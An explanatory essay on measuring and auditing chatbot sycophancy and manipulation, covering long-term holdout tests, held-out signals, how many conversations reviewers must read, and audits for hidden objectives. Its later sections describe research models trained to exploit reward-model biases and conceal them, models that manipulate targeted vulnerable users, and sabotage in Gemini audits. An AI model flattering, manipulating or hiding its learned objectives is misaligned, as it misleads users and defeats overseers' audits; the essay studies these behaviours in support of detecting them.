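Suppose one group of tenants uses a flattering chatbot for three months while another uses a plain one, and then both use the plain one. If the first group gives a thumbs-up to 55% of the plain chatbot's letters and the second to 60%, the flattering version has changed what people approve of. Tenants who had learned some housing law would also become harder to please, so someone would have to look at which letters the first group now rejects to tell whether the change was harmful.

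A post-period produces a result only at the end. To get results sooner, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally got the old treatment, and gave it the new treatment for that day only. Comparing this group with the people who had been getting the new treatment all along shows how far habits have shifted, since both groups see the same thing that day and differ only in what they saw before.

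Google found that people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a chatbot's influence followed such a curve and covered half the distance in 30 days. After a week, it would have covered

1 − 0.5^(7/30) = 0.15

A seven-day test like Meta's would then end when users had undergone only 15% of the eventual change.

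Google's studies usually lasted about three months. They contributed to its decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, even though short tests might have suggested that more ads meant more money. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measures, such as the quality of the ads and of the pages they lead to. A chatbot company could similarly run a few slow studies to learn which quick measures to trust, but it would have few examples to learn from because each three-month study supplies only one.

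Chatbots raise problems that search ads don't. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, those memories carry over into the post-period, and the test measures changes in the memory as well as in the person. The company would have to run the test with memory switched off or give both groups equivalent memories. People who quit during the three months also drop out of the ratings, so the company has to count how many left each group. Users on the old version also go without improvements, which is hard to justify when an improvement fixes a safety problem.

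The method would be especially useful for a fast loop such as Composer's, because users kept on one version for three months would provide a baseline for measuring the combined effect of more than 400 updates.

### Signals, prompts and judges kept out of training

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that recommender systems serve people's considered, forward-looking preferences. A platform can ask users directly what they want, run surveys, or rely on signals that are deliberate, clear or take effort to give. For the letter to the landlord, the company could ask the tenant a month later whether the boiler works, because a compliment from the chatbot might influence how the tenant remembers it but not whether the boiler gets repaired.

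The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests such signals as targets for optimisation. A company that optimises for all of them has none left to check the result, so it has to leave at least one out of the training data. Holding out the thumbs-ups of a random 5% of users would show whether the model pleases people whose ratings it never trained on. But those people probably like compliments as much as other users do, so this check alone could miss that the model has learned to flatter.

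A signal can also stop being an independent check even if the company never trains the policy on it. ChatGPT's GPT-5 system has a router, which decides whether a question goes to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models and how often they prefer the responses. Those preference rates no longer provide an independent check on the router's decisions, even if they never affect how either model writes. A survey loses its independence more slowly if a company uses it to rank 20 candidates, releases the winner and then builds on it. The survey stays more independent if the company uses it only to reject candidates that do badly.

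Held-out prompts test only whether the model's gains extend beyond the kind of request it trained on. Meta keeps the conversations it uses for evaluation separate from those it trains on. But if the same reward model scores both sets, this separation can't reveal that the reward model is wrong, because one that rewards compliments on training prompts will also reward them on new ones.

The choice of prompts matters too, as the GPT-4o update showed. Good results on a broad set of prompts reveal little about sycophancy if few of the prompts could elicit it. A test for a tenancy chatbot might include tenants who propose something foolish, such as refusing to let the repairer in. A housing adviser could write down beforehand what a good answer must include, so that the grade doesn't depend on how pleasant the answer is. Staff will gradually tune the model to any test they see often, so the company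 has to replace some prompts from time to time.

A second reward model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so the company should train it on judgments from people who know something that users don't, such as housing advisers.

### How many conversations to read

Someone has to read at least some of the conversations. Suppose a chatbot has learned to target 2% of its users, as happened in the simulated therapy experiments, and manipulates them in half of their conversations. If everyone has about the same number of conversations, 1% of all conversations are affected. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is

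0.99^n

This comes to 37% for 100 conversations and under 1% for 500. It assumes that reviewers recognise manipulation whenever they see it. If they recognise it only one time in five, the visible share falls from 1% to 0.2%:

| Conversations read | Chance of missing the problem if reviewers recognise every case | Chance if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |
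| 2,500 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

Reviewers who recognise a fifth of the cases must read five times as many conversations to get the same result. Training them better, or telling them how the user behaved in earlier conversations, could save a lot of reading.

Reviewers might also fix individual bad answers without realising that the model gives them to a particular kind of person. A sample of 500 conversations would contain about five affected ones, probably with five different people.

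Reading several conversations from each user makes the pattern easier to see. If reviewers read ten conversations from each of 100 users, a targeted user will typically show the behaviour in about five of the ten. But the sample has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including no targeted users. With 230 users, the chance falls to about 1%.

The company can review fewer conversations by sampling from users it expects to be affected. Suppose a rough screen for signs of dependence on the chatbot selects a group in which 20% of users are targets and one conversation in ten is affected. A random sample of 50 conversations from this group would miss the problem only 0.5% of the time. However, the screen requires the company to examine sensitive conversations closely, and it finds only the kinds of vulnerability that someone thought to look for.

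OpenAI measured the fall in sycophancy with GPT-5 on a random sample of responses, so a small group of users could have had a very different experience without changing the figures much.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Reviewers can look for bad answers, but it is harder to discover what objective a model has learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could do so. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors, who weren't told what the fault was, then tried to find it. The model was an extreme version of a chatbot that flatters users because flattery scores well.

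Marks and colleagues' model wasn't public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar one from Meta's Llama 3.3 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers with unnecessary decimal places or a film recommendation at the end. Next they trained it on preference pairs in which the chosen answers exploited these biases. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this when questioned.

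Five of the biases were kept out of the preference pairs as a holdout. The model exploited these too, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them and had never been rewarded for exploiting them. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. A model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers didn't generalise as well as the one trained on pairs.

The experiment shows that a model can learn such an objective, but it doesn't show that training on users' choices would produce one. Sheshadri and colleagues told their model what reward models supposedly score highly, then rewarded it for acting on that information. A chatbot in a data flywheel would have to infer most of this from its rewards and its pre-training data.

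After the replica was trained to conceal its biases, questioning it was almost useless. Having it write the user's next message or continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely also failed. In the original work, Marks and colleagues had got some information about the biases from 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with these two methods. Examining the replica's internal activity was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature, a recurring pattern in that activity, that appeared both when the model exploited various biases and when it read the documents about them. They didn't test whether auditors who didn't know what to look for would have understood it.

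Human audits are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same game again once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deference to users, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned the model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue.

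With ordinary chat, the investigator reliably found flattery, because the flattering models showed it in everyday answers, but it found deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. This rose to 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that holds long test conversations with a model. Petri wasn't better in general, since overall success with it was 30.9%, but some behaviour seems to emerge only in longer conversations. An auditor who tests a companion chatbot only in single exchanges is therefore likely to miss some of its behaviour.

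Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. A data flywheel teaches a model through chosen answers and rewards, so its models are probably closer to the ones trained on conversations. But companies don't normally train their chatbots to hide a tendency to flatter, so an auditor might get a more honest answer from a real product than from these models, if the product can describe any of what it has learned.

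At these success rates, a clean audit is weak reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful incentive, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such incentives and reports nothing, the chance that the model has one falls only to

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%

With a detection rate of 35.5%, it would fall to 14%. Repeating the audit is of limited help, because the same investigator may miss the same behaviour each time. Real audits are also harder because a company doesn't know whether its model has one hidden behaviour, several or none, whereas the AuditBench investigator knew there was something to find.

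Companies also audit their own products, though often for other faults. *Gram* (2026) describes an automated audit of Google's Gemini models for sabotage, which doesn't test whether a model tries to win users' approval. In 17 simulated situations that gave the models a reason to sabotage their work, they misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager. Because the situations were designed to provoke misbehaviour, this rate doesn't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

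Auditors of a data flywheel have one advantage over the players of an auditing game, because the company knows what it rewarded. If Meta trains on thumbs-ups, its auditors can start with the answers that get the most of them. They could then give the model the same request from two invented users, one whose stored memories suggest that they reward praise and one whose memories suggest that they dislike it. A housing adviser could judge whether the facts in the letter change along with the tone.
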